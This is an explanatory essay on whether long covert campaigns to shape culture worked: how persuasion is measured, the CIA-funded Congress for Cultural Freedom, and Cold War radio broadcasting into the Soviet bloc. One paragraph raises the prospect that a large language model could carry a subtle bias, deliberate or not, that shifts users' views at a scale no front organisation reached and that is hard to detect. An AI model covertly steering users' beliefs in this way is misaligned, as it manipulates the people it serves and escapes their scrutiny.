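# How effective slow covert campaigns to shape culture have been, and whether AI could run them

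## What a slow covert campaign is and how its effect can be measured

A slow covert campaign is an organised effort, lasting years, to change beliefs, norms or institutions while hiding who is behind it. For example, the CIA secretly paid for magazines and conferences through the Congress for Cultural Freedom, the Soviet Union spread a story that AIDS was an American weapon, and cigarette makers spent decades casting doubt on the harms of smoking. Audiences did not know who the sponsor was, so they could not weigh its motives.

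The length of such campaigns makes their results hard to judge. Suppose a foreign government secretly funded a country's literary magazines, student congresses and radio talks for twenty years to build support for a military alliance, and support rose from 40 to 55 percent. It would be hard to know whether the funding caused the rise, because over the same period the country also grew richer, many older voters died, and perhaps the rival power invaded a neighbour. The sponsor's archive, if it ever opens, will show what the sponsor bought but probably very little about whose mind changed.

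The usual instrument is a front organisation, which appears independent but has a sponsor that secretly funds or directs it. Many of the people who work for or with a front are unwitting participants, who don't know who the sponsor is. Troy (2002), reviewing Frances Stonor Saunders's book *The Cultural Cold War* in the CIA's own journal, says that only a few beneficiaries of the agency's cultural money knew where it came from, though many suspected. The agency passed the money through existing foundations and through bogus ones it had set up for the purpose.

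A covert campaign can hide its sponsor, its message, or both. A front organization's magazine is sold openly, and only the source of its money is secret. A known sponsor can instead hide the message. For example, a textbook may influence readers by what it leaves out, without their noticing any attempt to persuade them. Campaigns that hid only the sponsor are easier to study afterwards, because the articles and broadcasts survive and only the financial records are missing.

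Some sponsors want to change a group's norms as well as its opinions. A norm is a shared expectation about what people in a group do or ought to do, such as the expectation that nobody smokes in a classroom. Norms can shift while private opinions stay the same, because people take cues from one another. The European Digital Media Observatory's *Confrontation with Russia leads to poverty* describes a leaked plan by the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor, to turn Latvian values towards Russia through a "peaceful social revolution". The plan had limited success.

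### Output, reach, effect and durability

Output is what a campaign produces, such as articles, books and online comments. Reach is the number of people who come across it. Effect is the change in what those people think or do as a result, and durability is how much of that change remains months or years later. A high level of one does not guarantee a high level of the next. For example, a front organization can print a great deal that nobody reads, and a popular article may please only readers who already agreed with it.

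Most claims of success are based only on output or reach, largely because those are the numbers available. The Social Design Agency is again an example. It ran much of Doppelgänger, an influence operation (a coordinated effort to sway an audience by deceptive means, today mostly online) that copied the websites of Western newspapers and planted false stories on the copies. Linna (2025) reports that the agency produced around 40,000 pieces of content and 33.9 million comments from January to April 2024. These figures don't measure whether any readers changed their opinions.

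Outside analysts have had the same trouble. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* sorts influence operations into six categories, mainly by how far they spread. The lowest covers material that stays in one community on one platform. Higher categories cover material picked up by the mainstream press and then by celebrities or politicians, and the top category covers operations that trigger a policy response or call for violence. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that analysts can apply the scale without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. That is reasonable for investigators who must decide quickly which network to worry about, but it suits slow campaigns badly. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale also fails for operations that work by building relationships inside a community,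 without needing to go viral.

*Estimating the Effects on the UK of State Information, Influence and Interference*, from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, similarly separates effort, exposure and effect. It calls the reach and engagement figures in most reporting, which come from marketing, "highly limited and likely misleading", and concludes that no adequate method yet exists for estimating the effects of state influence campaigns. It also distinguishes acute effects, which follow a particular event, from chronic ones, which build up through repeated targeting and are especially hard to measure.

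There is even less evidence on how long the effects last. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) reports on a review of 82 studies from 1995 to 2020 that compared people exposed to an influence operation with people who were not. The strongest findings came from studies of exposure to newspapers, radio and television over four to thirty years, or to social media over a few days. Both kinds of exposure could measurably affect beliefs or behaviour. No study looked at periods of weeks or months, and the short studies often had no follow-up, so it is often unclear whether their effects lasted longer than a week.

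The persuasive effect of a message is the difference in average opinion between people exposed to it and a comparison group, usually in percentage points. Retention is the share of that immediate effect that can still be measured later. If a broadcast moves opinion by 6 points and 2 points remain a year later, retention is one third.

### The persuasion rate

A persuasive effect on its own can mislead, because it depends on how many people got the message and how many already agreed. The economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, correct for both with a measure called the persuasion rate:

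f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treated group and the comparison group who hold the view, and eT and eC are the shares of each group who received the message. The last term, y0, is the share who would hold the view without the message. The result, f, is the fraction who changed their minds, out of the people who received the message and did not already agree with it.

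In an invented example, a sponsor secretly runs a radio station whose signal covers the west of a country and fades out towards the east. After ten years, 44 percent of westerners think the state should own the railways, compared with 41 percent of easterners. Surveys show that 60 percent of westerners and 10 percent of easterners listen to the station.

The gap in opinion is 3 points and the gap in exposure is 50 points, so the first part of the formula is 0.03 / 0.50 = 0.06. Nobody can observe y0 directly, but it can be calculated from the other numbers. Full exposure would raise support in a region by 6 points, so the 10 percent of easterners who listen raise it by 0.6 of a point in the east. Without the station, about 40 percent would have favoured state railways. The other 60 percent were open to persuasion, so f = 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10. This means the station persuaded one in ten of the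 listeners who did not already agree with it.

A persuasion rate of 10 percent looks more impressive than a 3-point gap, but the rate can also make a campaign's effect seem larger than it was. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, a mailing that raises turnout by one point has a persuasion rate of 50 percent, because only a tenth of the voters received it and 80 percent were going to vote anyway. Judging whether a society changed therefore requires the raw shift as well as the rate.

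The inputs are also uncertain for secret campaigns. When exposure is unknown, DellaVigna and Gentzkow assume that everyone in the treated group got the message and nobody in the comparison group did, which yields a lower bound on the persuasion rate. For the radio station, that bound is about 5 percent. A more serious problem, according to *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, is that the commonly used measure generally does not estimate the true causal rate, which is the chance that a person who would not have acted without the message acts with it. The measure often overstates that rate, so published persuasion rates are best read as rough estimates.

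### Counterfactuals and natural experiments

The calculation in the radio example is right only if opinion in the east matches what opinion in the west would have been without the station. If westerners already favored state railways by 3 points more before the station went on air, the true effect is zero and the calculation is wrong. What would have happened without the campaign is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so researchers look for a group of people whose opinions are likely to be close to it.

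In a laboratory, researchers create a comparison group by random assignment. In a natural experiment, chance or geography exposes some people and not others, and researchers compare the two groups. Between 1996 and 2000, some American towns got the conservative channel Fox News on cable and others did not, for reasons that were largely accidental after accounting for known differences between the towns. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the 2000 presidential vote was about half a percentage point higher where Fox was available, a persuasion rate of 11.6 percent. In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only major network that did not back the government party, and its signal covered only parts of the country. The persuasion rate there was 10.2 percent. NTV changed the vote share about five times as much as Fox did, but most of that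 difference disappears after accounting for how many people were exposed to each channel.

These results make it reasonable to expect that sustained one-sided media can influence some people. They overturned an older view that mass communication had "minimal effects", which scholars held for decades after surveys in the 1940s and 1950s followed American voters through presidential campaigns and found that most ended up more convinced of what they already believed. Fox and NTV were not covert fronts, though, and the outcome in both cases was a vote on a known date, which is far easier to measure than a shift in values.

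Slow campaigns also tend to leave no clean comparison group. A sponsor who cultivates a country's judges or leading editors leaves no part of the country unaffected. Even when a campaign reaches only some people directly, they talk to others, and norms in particular spread this way. The comparison group then changes along with the group the campaign targeted, so the measured difference between them shrinks even when the campaign is succeeding.

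### Three biases in the record

Where no natural experiment exists, judgements of success rely on documents and reputation. Both are biased, most obviously because operators overstate their results to the people who pay them. *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024) discusses some 3,000 files leaked from the Social Design Agency. Rid, a historian of disinformation, found a spreadsheet listing 163 press reports about the agency's work, and internal reports in which the agency boasted of this exposure before giving any figures for what it had done. According to Rid, Cold War operators did much the same, and some later admitted that they had exaggerated to get money and promotions.

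Pamment and Tsurtsumia conclude from the leaked files, in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025), that outsiders had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency turned countermeasures to its own advantage. CREST's *Disinformation* (2025) summarises a talk by the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, who says that people often overstate the impact of online influence campaigns and that there is little evidence of major effects.

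A second distortion comes from crediting a campaign with changes that would have happened anyway. *'Engineering Human Souls'*, in the newsletter pdjukes, describes a leaked target that defined success in Germany as the far-right party AfD polling at 20 percent. A party can reach 20 percent because of rents, immigration or an unpopular government, and the contractor would still have met its target. Competent operators make this distortion worse without meaning to, because they amplify quarrels that already divide a country. The better they choose those quarrels, the more closely the campaign's apparent effect resembles what would have happened without it.

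The sample also leaves out campaigns that were never exposed. Diplomatic Courier's *The Dark Arts of Statecraft* raises the question of how many operations have escaped detection. Some of these may have been highly successful, while others presumably achieved so little that no journalist, defector or court had cause to look. We can't determine the proportions from the cases that surfaced.

The intelligence scholars Rory Cormac, Calder Walton and Damien Van Puyvelde go further and question whether "success" is a property of a covert action at all. They treat it as a label that an operation earns when influential observers judge that it met its goals, that judgement lasts, and few people object to the state's methods or the political consequences. Their evidence comes from the CIA's supposed golden age. The agency secretly backed the Christian Democrats in Italy's 1948 election, and they won,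 but the United States was also openly promising aid, and the CIA's own historians, who have all the records, still disagree about how much the secret support mattered. In Guatemala in 1954, the government fell just as the agency's operation seemed beyond saving, and according to the official history, the agency never learned why. The belief in the CIA's power survived because it let Washington feel powerful and gave the losing side in each country a foreign culprit to blame.

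This account of how reputations form is convincing, and it is a good reason to discount a campaign's fame as evidence that it worked. But a campaign's effect on beliefs does not depend on the stories told about it later. Russian voters within range of NTV voted differently from those outside it. Cormac, Walton and Van Puyvelde separate whether an operation met its objectives from whether the state ran it properly and whether it helped or hurt the sponsor politically. Researchers can still answer much of the narrower question of whether an operation changed minds by using a comparison group.

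A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, so it can answer questions, draft letters and argue a case in fluent prose. More than a billion people now use AI tools, many of which are built on such models. A bias too slight for any one user to notice, whether deliberate or not, could therefore reach a larger audience than any front organisation ever had. It would also leave few unexposed people to serve as a comparison when measuring its effect.

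## The CIA's Congress for Cultural Freedom, 1950 to 1967

The Congress for Cultural Freedom was an international association of writers, scholars and artists that the CIA secretly funded from 1950 to 1966. From an office in Paris, it ran conferences, concerts, a news service and many magazines. Historians have the magazines and much of the agency's correspondence but still disagree about whether the Congress changed anyone's mind.

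### From a counter-demonstration to a permanent front

The Congress grew out of American efforts to answer Soviet-sponsored peace conferences. In March 1949, 800 artists and writers attended one at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel in New York. The philosopher Sidney Hook, an ex-communist, gathered a group of liberals and socialists who put awkward questions to the Soviet delegates and drew much of the press coverage. *Origins of the Congress for Cultural Freedom, 1949-1950*, by the CIA historian Michael Warner, describes how officers in the agency's new covert action arm read the news reports and wondered how they could use such people. The following month they secretly paid for delegates to attend a counter-conference in Paris. The Paris conference went badly. Many of the intellectuals there barely concealed their dislike of the United States, and at one point anarchists disrupted the meeting.

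Michael Josselson, an Estonian-born former buyer for an American department store chain, had a better plan. He spoke four languages and worked in Berlin as a cultural officer for the American occupation government. His proposal, which reached Washington in January 1950, called for a cultural gathering in West Berlin, followed by a permanent committee. The covert action office budgeted $50,000 for the project, and its head, Frank Wisner, approved it in April.

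The meeting opened on 26 June 1950, a day after North Korea invaded the South. Almost 200 delegates took part, and 15,000 Berliners came to the closing rally. One panellist, the Austrian physicist Hans Thirring, disowned the speech he had prepared, which took neither side in the Cold War, because the invasion had destroyed his trust in Stalin's peaceful intentions. His change of mind owed at least as much to the invasion as to the Congress. For nearly every later claim about what the Congress achieved, it is similarly hard to separate its influence from that of other events.

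In Berlin, the ex-communist novelists Arthur Koestler and Ignazio Silone argued about how to oppose communism. Koestler wanted to attack it directly, while Silone thought the West should take away its moral appeal through social reform. Josselson preferred Silone's approach, which suited the CIA's emerging strategy of backing the "non-communist left". Conservatives already opposed the Soviet Union, but communists might still win over socialists and liberals, who were more likely to listen to each other than to an American official. *Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999), a once-secret history of three CIA fronts, describes the aim as "drying the pools of potential Communist support".

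The Congress became permanent in November 1950, and Josselson ran it for the next sixteen years. By June 1960 it had committees in 19 countries, according to Warner's CIA history. The New Republic's *The Congress For Cultural Freedom’s Ultimate Failure* puts the total number of countries where it was active at 35.

### The money, the magazines and who knew

CIA money reached the Congress through foundations, above all the Farfield Foundation. Its best-known trustee was Julius Fleischmann, a rich man with a yacht. Irving Kristol, the first American co-editor of the Congress's London magazine *Encounter*, recalled in 1967 that this cover had convinced him because the trustees were obviously wealthy enough to meet the magazine's deficit of about $40,000 a year, and because Farfield also supported other causes, such as a Shakespeare festival in Connecticut. According to a document quoted in Mary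 Ferrell Foundation's *Cryptonym*, the agency gave this kind of foundation substance by starting it with a large grant and investing the money to produce an income.

*Encounter* first appeared in October 1953. It published Bertrand Russell, W. H. Auden, Mary McCarthy and Isaiah Berlin, and its politics were close to those of the British Labour Party's right wing. The British government secretly paid a smaller share of the costs. New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (1999) describes brown envelopes handed to the managing editor, and cheques signed by the film director Alexander Korda and the millionaire Victor Rothschild, who both knew what they were doing. Harding's *‘Our greatest asset’* records that Josselson, who was responsible for more than twenty magazines, called *Encounter* "our greatest asset" in 1964.

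Josselson and his colleague John Hunt knew that the CIA was funding the Congress, and CIA officers briefed Hook in 1952. Koestler did not know, nor did Melvin Lasky, the journalist who had organised much of the Berlin meeting and later co-edited *Encounter*. Thomas Braden, who had run the CIA division responsible for the Congress, later revealed that the agency also had an agent in *Encounter*'s editorial office.

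Rumours of American secret funding began in 1950, however, and many participants preferred not to look into them. Walter Laqueur, who co-edited the Congress's journal *Soviet Survey*, admitted that he had not tried hard to find out. Norman Podhoretz, who competed for a job at *Encounter* in 1958, thought the rumours were a romantic fantasy and later wrote that the truth might not have stopped him. Kristol could not believe that John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, would pay for a group of social democrats. According to Warner's CIA history, people in England took American sponsorship of *Encounter* for granted by late 1953. Some readers could therefore allow for an American bias, although they did not know that the sponsor was an intelligence agency.

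### Sponsored people with their own agenda

A sponsor who wants credible allies has to find people with reputations of their own, who hold opinions the sponsor does not share. Josselson dealt with this by letting the Congress criticise the United States. In April 1953 it asked President Eisenhower to spare Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who faced execution for passing atomic secrets to Moscow. One of its committees later cabled protests against segregation to the governor of Alabama. Josselson thought such statements did no harm and gave the Congress a reputation for integrity among the intellectuals it wanted to reach.

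The American branch caused more trouble. Its members disagreed about Joseph McCarthy, the senator who was hunting for communists in American institutions, and CIA leaders feared he would turn on them next. In 1954 the branch helped publish a book attacking McCarthy. Conservative members resigned in protest, and liberals complained that it was too kind to him. Several members also objected that Josselson tolerated foreign criticism of the United States. The CIA withdrew its money, and the branch suspended its activities in January 1957, to the agency's relief.

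The magazines were hardly easier to steer. In the Los Angeles Review of Books, the historian Patrick Iber reviews a collection of fifteen studies of them. *Science and Freedom* lasted seven years with a tiny circulation, and its editor, George Polanyi, mostly ignored suggestions from Paris. He even printed an article arguing that Chinese academics under Mao were in some ways better off than those in non-communist countries. *Cuadernos*, the Spanish-language magazine, did not improve despite constant attention from Josselson. *Encounter*, which he mostly left alone, did best. Iber concludes that when interference from Paris mattered, it often made a magazine less influential. But a magazine's failure could also have led to the interference, by giving its sponsor more reason to step in.

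Direct censorship was rare. Iber finds only a handful of documented cases in which Josselson blocked an article in *Encounter*. The best-known article he blocked was "America! America!", a harsh essay on American culture by the critic Dwight Macdonald, which the Congress's Italian magazine then published. In his review of Saunders's *The Cultural Cold War*, Troy finds that she cites only two cases of CIA intervention, both doubtful, out of roughly 2,000 articles and reviews.

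But a count of blocked articles is a poor measure of influence if the sponsor chose the editors. Soon after the exposure, the Irish critic Conor Cruise O'Brien argued in *Some Encounters with the Culturally Free* that the CIA would have had no need to pressure an editor it had picked for his views. Warner agrees in part. He writes that a secret subsidy brings even an existing organisation's interests closer to the sponsor's. But he also writes that these organisations had "wills of their own", and that the CIA could not buy anti-communism in general, only particular anti-communists who disagreed with one another.

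The disagreement was useful to the CIA as well. Warner quotes an internal agency history that calls the public display of unorthodox views a strong weapon against communist uniformity. This makes the Congress's independence hard to interpret, because an article attacking American policy might show either that the CIA had lost control of a magazine or that the magazine was working as intended.

### Exposure in 1966 and 1967

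In April 1966 the *New York Times* linked the Congress and *Encounter* to the CIA. Well-known supporters, including the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, vouched for the Congress's independence. *Encounter*'s editors wrote to the newspaper that their money had come from recognised foundations and that they were "beholden to no one" (their letter survives in a CIA clipping, *Freedom of Encounter Magazine*). The CIA ended its support that September, and the Ford Foundation took over the funding.

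The decisive leak came from another front the CIA financed, the National Student Association. Its fundraiser, Michael Wood, wanted more authority over his work, and in March 1966 the association's president explained to him why he could not have it. Later that year Wood lost his job and took a 50-page memo to *Ramparts*, a little-known political magazine. Warner suspects he did it for revenge.

*Ramparts* broke the story in February 1967 and mentioned the Congress only in passing, but it named some of the foundations that had passed on the CIA's money. Because the CIA had used one network of foundations for many fronts, reporters identified dozens more organisations in less than a week. In May, Braden published an article defending the programme, in which he disclosed that the agency had placed agents in the Congress's secretariat and at *Encounter*.

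People in poorer or more hostile countries suffered the most. Ugandan authorities jailed the editor of a Congress-affiliated journal as "a CIA agent", and someone firebombed the house of an affiliated editor in Japan. In London, Prospect's *The mystery behind “Encounter” magazine* (2022) recounts, Stephen Spender and Frank Kermode resigned from *Encounter*, while Lasky stayed. Spender, who had edited the magazine since 1953, complained in a letter quoted by elle laren in *Stephen Spender and the CIA* that someone deceived in this way takes on the appearance "either of knave or of fool". Other unwitting participants faced the same choice. They could say they had suspected something and have to explain why they never asked, or say they had not and look naive.

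Iber reports that *Encounter*'s circulation peaked at around 30,000 copies, and that the magazine lost only about a third of its subscribers after the scandal and lasted into the 1990s. The scandal did more harm to the Latin American magazine *Mundo Nuevo*, discrediting it just as it was becoming important. *Mundo Nuevo* had published a chapter of Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude* before the novel came out.

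The Congress itself declined until it dissolved in 1979. Its assembly condemned the CIA, defended the organisation's record and renamed it, and Josselson left. Ford's money ran out at the end of 1972. Laqueur believed that CIA money had allowed the Congress more freedom than a foundation would have. Iber found that Ford interfered with *Mundo Nuevo* far more directly than the CIA ever did, which gives that view some support. But the decline does not show that secret funding worked better than open funding, because the Congress lost its cover, its organiser and much of its reputation at almost the same time.

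### Did it change what intellectuals thought?

Historians who disagree about the Congress are often answering different questions. Saunders's main charge is about intellectual life in the West. In a passage Troy quotes, she argues that the real harm was interference with "the natural procedures of intellectual enquiry", rather than the coercion or corruption of writers. The record of hidden payments supports her complaint about how debate took place, but it does not show that the payments changed anyone's beliefs. Troy objects that Saunders names nobody whose intellectual growth suffered or who changed sides after learning about the CIA's role.

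The subsidized magazines support Saunders's argument better than the blocked articles do. Iber writes that most of the magazines depended on subsidies to survive and that liberal anti-communism would have struggled to sustain itself without CIA backing. The Congress also propped up the American journal *Partisan Review* by buying copies in bulk. The money therefore probably changed which views had well-produced magazines behind them, even though editors mostly printed what they liked. Its effect on readers is less clear, because Iber also finds that most of the magazines never had much of an audience.

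Hugh Wilford's *The Mighty Wurlitzer* (2008) focuses on how much control the CIA had. In Iber's summary, Wilford argues that the people the CIA paid sometimes didn't do what it wanted, even when it gave them directions. The quarrels in New York and the editors who ignored the Paris headquarters support this. His claim is the easiest to check because letters and memos record who obeyed whom. But it leaves open whether the Congress persuaded people, because writers following their own agenda could have served the CIA very well, perhaps better than obedient ones.

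In his history of the Congress, *The Liberal Conspiracy*, Peter Coleman credits it with defending freedom when Soviet propaganda had a powerful hold on Western intellectuals. By the time the Congress ended, he wrote, that propaganda "was no longer credible". An article in The American Interest quotes him alongside similar praise from the diplomat George Kennan and from Laqueur, who thought later events had vindicated the Congress as fully as any organisation in modern history. The article concedes that the Congress's influence is hard to separate from that of the East German revolt of 1953 and the Polish and Hungarian uprisings of 1956.

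The Soviet invasion that crushed the Hungarian uprising proved the Congress's writers right about the Soviet Union, but that doesn't show that their work was effective. The invasion also gave people who had never read them a reason to give up on communism. Iber suggests that the Congress's French magazine, *Preuves*, became more important because the invasion confirmed what it had been arguing. In that case, the magazine gained at least as much from the invasion as it added to people's understanding of it.

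Warner calls the Congress one of the CIA's more daring and effective covert operations of the Cold War. His judgement carries special weight because he could read the files, but he dedicated his history to Josselson's memory, and the evidence he cites is thin. Some of it comes from the yearly requests to renew the project, which officers wrote to keep their funding. In the request for 1955, they reported "notable success" in drawing intellectuals into the struggle against communism.

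His most specific example is a 1957 conference in Tokyo. The Congress helped send American writers, including John Steinbeck and Ralph Ellison, and then took credit for making Japanese intellectuals less neutral in the Cold War. The evidence was heavy press coverage and a Japanese journalist's remark that the event was worth ten years of work by the official American information service. Press coverage measures reach rather than persuasion, and the invasion of Hungary less than a year earlier could also have made the intellectuals less neutral.

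Warner ends with a more modest claim. By 1967, he writes, few serious observers still believed that communism had advanced culture, and the Congress deserves "some credit" for this. He adds that it influenced dissidents in the Soviet bloc, citing an unpublished memoir by Laqueur. In the declassified copy, the CIA has blacked out the passage just before this verdict, so better evidence may exist. The public evidence supports the view that the Congress was well run and widely noticed, but does not establish that it changed many minds.

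Troy doubts that it did, and he faults Saunders for never examining the results of the programmes she condemns. He guesses that two American labour organisers, Irving Brown and Jay Lovestone, won more people over through European trade unions than any twenty members of the Congress or all the articles in *Encounter*. He also suspects that clumsy Soviet conduct mattered far more than any Western propaganda. The second guess fits the timing of 1956 well, though Troy offers no measurements for either. According to Saunders, the CIA subsidised Brown and Lovestone too, so if Troy is right about the unions, the credit belongs to a different covert programme.

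### Contrary results in Latin America

In *Neither Peace nor Freedom* (2015), Iber argues that the Congress produced results in Latin America that the CIA did not want. Its early organisers there were often European exiles who had suffered under Stalinists, but their audiences had not lived under communist rule and strongly resented local dictators and their American backers. One organiser, Julián Gorkin, read out a telegram from Guatemala's military ruler supporting cultural freedom and was surprised when colleagues objected.

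In Cuba, people active in the Congress's local association helped Fidel Castro take power while the United States still supported the dictator Fulgencio Batista. Jorge Mañach edited "History Will Absolve Me", the courtroom speech that made Castro a recognised leader of the opposition. Mario Llerena smuggled a *New York Times* reporter into the mountains to interview Castro, and Batista later said the resulting articles had made Castro "a legendary figure".

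This evidence is more specific than anything Coleman or Warner offers, because it identifies particular people and what they did. But like theirs, it doesn't show what would have happened without the Congress. Mañach and Llerena might well have helped Castro anyway, and Castro might have won without them. The Cuban case does show that people can gain contacts and standing from a sponsor and then work for someone else. It is weaker evidence that the Congress changed the course of the revolution.

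### A comparison that could isolate the effect

No quantitative study appears to isolate the Congress's effect on what intellectuals or the wider public believed. Circulation figures measure only reach, and even *Encounter*'s peak of about 30,000 copies was far too small to move national opinion directly. Any effect on the public had to come through the teachers, journalists and politicians who read it. The best starting point for researchers is therefore the intellectuals' own writings.

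Researchers could compare writers whom the Congress drew in early, between 1953 and 1955 for example, with similar writers who joined only in the 1960s. Until they joined, the later group would indicate how the early joiners' writing might have changed without the Congress. In an invented example, the share of political essays hostile to the Soviet Union rises from 40 percent in 1952 to 80 percent in 1959 among the early joiners, and from 35 to 70 percent among the later joiners. The estimated effect of joining is the difference between the two increases, which is 5 points. Looking only at the early joiners' 40-point increase would overstate the effect, because the events of 1956 also influenced writers who had not yet joined.

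The estimate would be right only if the two groups' views would otherwise have changed in the same way. The early joiners may already have been losing faith in communism faster, which researchers could check by reading what both groups wrote before 1953. The later joiners probably also read *Encounter*, which would make the measured effect too small.

Comparing countries might also help. *The Cultural Cold War in Western Europe*, a collection of historical essays, has one chapter on the Congress in Denmark called "Out of Tune" and another called "The Absent Dutch", which suggests that the Congress was much weaker in some countries than in others. But the CIA chose its targets deliberately, and if it spent most where communism was most popular, a simple comparison could make the Congress look useless or even harmful.

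Saunders's claim that the money distorted intellectual life needs a different test, which could use the Nigerian magazine *Black Orpheus*. The magazine had been publishing for five years before its first contact with the Congress in 1962, when its Nigerian government support ran out. Readers who did not know the dates of the articles could score the magazine's politics before and after 1962, then do the same for African magazines that never took the money. If *Black Orpheus* moved towards the Congress's views and the others did not, that would be evidence that the subsidy changed what the magazine published.

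## Western radio and books sent into the Soviet bloc

The CIA's radio stations reached far more people than *Encounter* ever did. Radio Free Europe began broadcasting on 4 July 1950 and later transmitted from Munich to Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. Radio Liberty began broadcasting to the Soviet Union on 1 March 1953. The agency secretly funded both until 1971, when open funding through a public board began to replace its money. Although the stations hid their sponsor, they wanted as many people as possible to hear their message.

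Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty both aimed to be the home station that each country would have had if its press were free. The Hoover Institution's *Cold War Broadcasting Impact*, a report on a 2004 conference of former broadcasters, communist officials, dissidents and historians, describes how émigrés ran the language services. At Radio Free Europe, managers usually checked political programmes only after they had aired. Listeners heard news, religion, sport and music. Radio Liberty also broadcast readings of banned books such as *Doctor Zhivago*, as well as the secret 1956 speech in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes.

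The sponsor's secrecy probably mattered less to listeners than it had to the writers in the Congress for Cultural Freedom. Communist media constantly told listeners that the broadcasters were Western agents, and many took this into account when judging what they heard. Eugeniusz Smolar, who once ran the BBC's Polish service, recalled that Poles in the 1960s commonly thought the truth lay somewhere between what Radio Free Europe said and what the regime said. A station also didn't need to hide its sponsor to attract an audience. The Voice of America, which belonged openly to the US government, had more Soviet listeners than Radio Liberty until 1988, although heavier Soviet jamming of Radio Liberty explains part of the gap.

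In the early 1950s balloons also carried leaflets over the border, and later the sponsors sent books and periodicals by post and with travellers. Alfred Reisch's *Hot Books in the Cold War* and Charlie English's *The CIA Book Club* are histories of the CIA's part in this. American agencies outside the CIA also hid their involvement in distributing books. Barnhisel's *Cold Warriors of the Book* describes a government project of the 1950s that translated American books and sold them abroad without revealing its role. It targeted educated elites, many of whom considered the United States a cultural wasteland. Officials in Washington worried that they were losing, because by 1961 the Soviet Union was producing about 40 million books a year in the languages of non-communist countries. They judged by output and assumed that the books persuaded people.

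The effect of mailed books is especially hard to measure because senders chose the recipients, whereas radio signals reached some districts and missed others for reasons unrelated to politics. Any recipients who later became dissidents may already have been leaning that way when they were chosen.

### Estimating an audience without surveys

The stations could not send interviewers into the Soviet Union, so Radio Liberty's research unit arranged interviews with Soviet citizens travelling abroad. Independent institutes interviewed more than 50,000 of these travellers between 1972 and 1990, according to the Hoover Institution's *Measuring the Audience to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*, by R. Eugene Parta, who directed the unit. The unit also surveyed over 25,000 emigrants, but used their answers only as a cross-check and for detail on listening habits.

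Travellers were more often male, urban, educated and members of the Communist Party than other Soviet citizens. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) corrected for this with a computer model, which the Hoover Institution's *The MIT Mass Media Computer Simulation Methodology* explains. They divided the population into 480 groups by age, education, sex, town or country, region and party membership. They estimated the share of listeners in each group and weighted it by the group's real size. Suppose educated city dwellers are a quarter of the population but three quarters of the travellers, and 40 percent of them listen, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. Then 35 percent of the travellers listen, but the weighted estimate for the whole population is 25 percent.

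The estimates were weakest for groups that seldom travelled. One old, uneducated village woman might represent a very large number of people, so a single wrong answer could noticeably change the estimate. The model also couldn't correct for the Soviet authorities' screening of travellers for loyalty. Loyal citizens probably listened less, or were less willing to admit it, which would make the estimates too low.

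In the 1980s, about a quarter of Soviet adults listened to a Western station in an average week, according to the Hoover Institution's *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*. The share listening to Radio Liberty each week rose from about 7 percent in 1980 to 10 percent in 1985, and reached 16.8 percent in late 1989, after the Soviet Union had stopped jamming it. Estimates for the 1970s are less reliable. The estimate for Radio Liberty fell from 11 percent in 1970–72 to 4 percent in 1977–78, but the audience researcher R. Eugene Parta could not tell how much of the general decline in those years was real and how much came from better sampling.

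Parta's unit also had a stake in its results. CEU Review of Books' *An Insider's View of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty* notes how much they mattered for the stations' survival. But secret Soviet surveys in the 1970s also support the claim of a large audience, finding that more than half of the urban population listened to foreign radio fairly regularly. The two sources differ on why people listened. In Parta's data, listeners mainly wanted information, whereas in the Soviet surveys 69 percent of listeners tuned in for music and 45 percent for international news.

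Poland's audience figures show that secret government records can be as biased as a broadcaster's publicity. The official polling centre secretly reported that 48 percent of adults listened to Radio Free Europe in 1980 and 53 percent in 1981, close to the station's own estimates. After the government imposed martial law, the centre reported only 16 percent for 1983 and revised its 1980 figure to 15 percent. A military academy's surveys of conscripts still showed 51 percent listening in 1983. Lechosław Gawlikowski, who compared the sources, concluded that the pollsters had deliberately lowered the numbers for their superiors.

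### Jamming as a sign of official worry

Parta and A. Ross Johnson, a former director of Radio Free Europe, cite Soviet spending on jamming as an indicator of the stations' impact. The Soviet Union eventually built about 3,000 transmitters to drown out roughly 150 Western ones, and spent considerably more on jamming than the West spent on broadcasting. Parta and Johnson also describe the Western programmes as very cheap by national security standards, though they give no total.

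Jamming shows what officials feared, but their fears could be far out of proportion. Romania's secret police recruited the terrorist Carlos the Jackal to act against Radio Free Europe, and ended up watching anyone who might intend to listen. Cold War Vignettes' *CIA lClandestine Radio Broadcasts to Eastern Europe and Soviet Union* (2026) covers smaller CIA stations, such as Radio Baikal and Radio Caucasus, that hid even their locations. When the Soviet culture minister attacked these stations by name in 1959, an American account treated the speech as proof of their significance, but the blog's short answer to whether they made a difference is no.

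The Soviet leadership may also have learned from its own polls that Western radio had become less of a threat. The weekly audience for all Western stations fell from 25.6 percent in 1985 to 18.9 percent in 1986, as Soviet media became livelier. In 1987 Moscow stopped jamming the BBC and the Voice of America. Parta suggests that the shrinking audience may have made this look safe.

### Hungary in 1956

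In the early 1950s, American officials wanted to weaken Soviet control of Eastern Europe and even roll it back, but they told broadcasters not to set off uprisings. James Conant, the American High Commissioner in Germany, called this "keeping the pot boiling". Radio Free Europe's principles forbade inciting violence or promising imminent liberation.

On the second day of the Hungarian uprising in October 1956, the head of the secret jamming operation in Budapest ordered technicians across the country to shut down their stations. Hungarians could then hear Western broadcasts from Munich clearly. The historian István Rév argues that the end of the jamming may have persuaded people that help was coming, because it was hard to imagine that Western soldiers would not follow the broadcasts. No Western army came, and thousands of people died when the Soviet army crushed the revolt.

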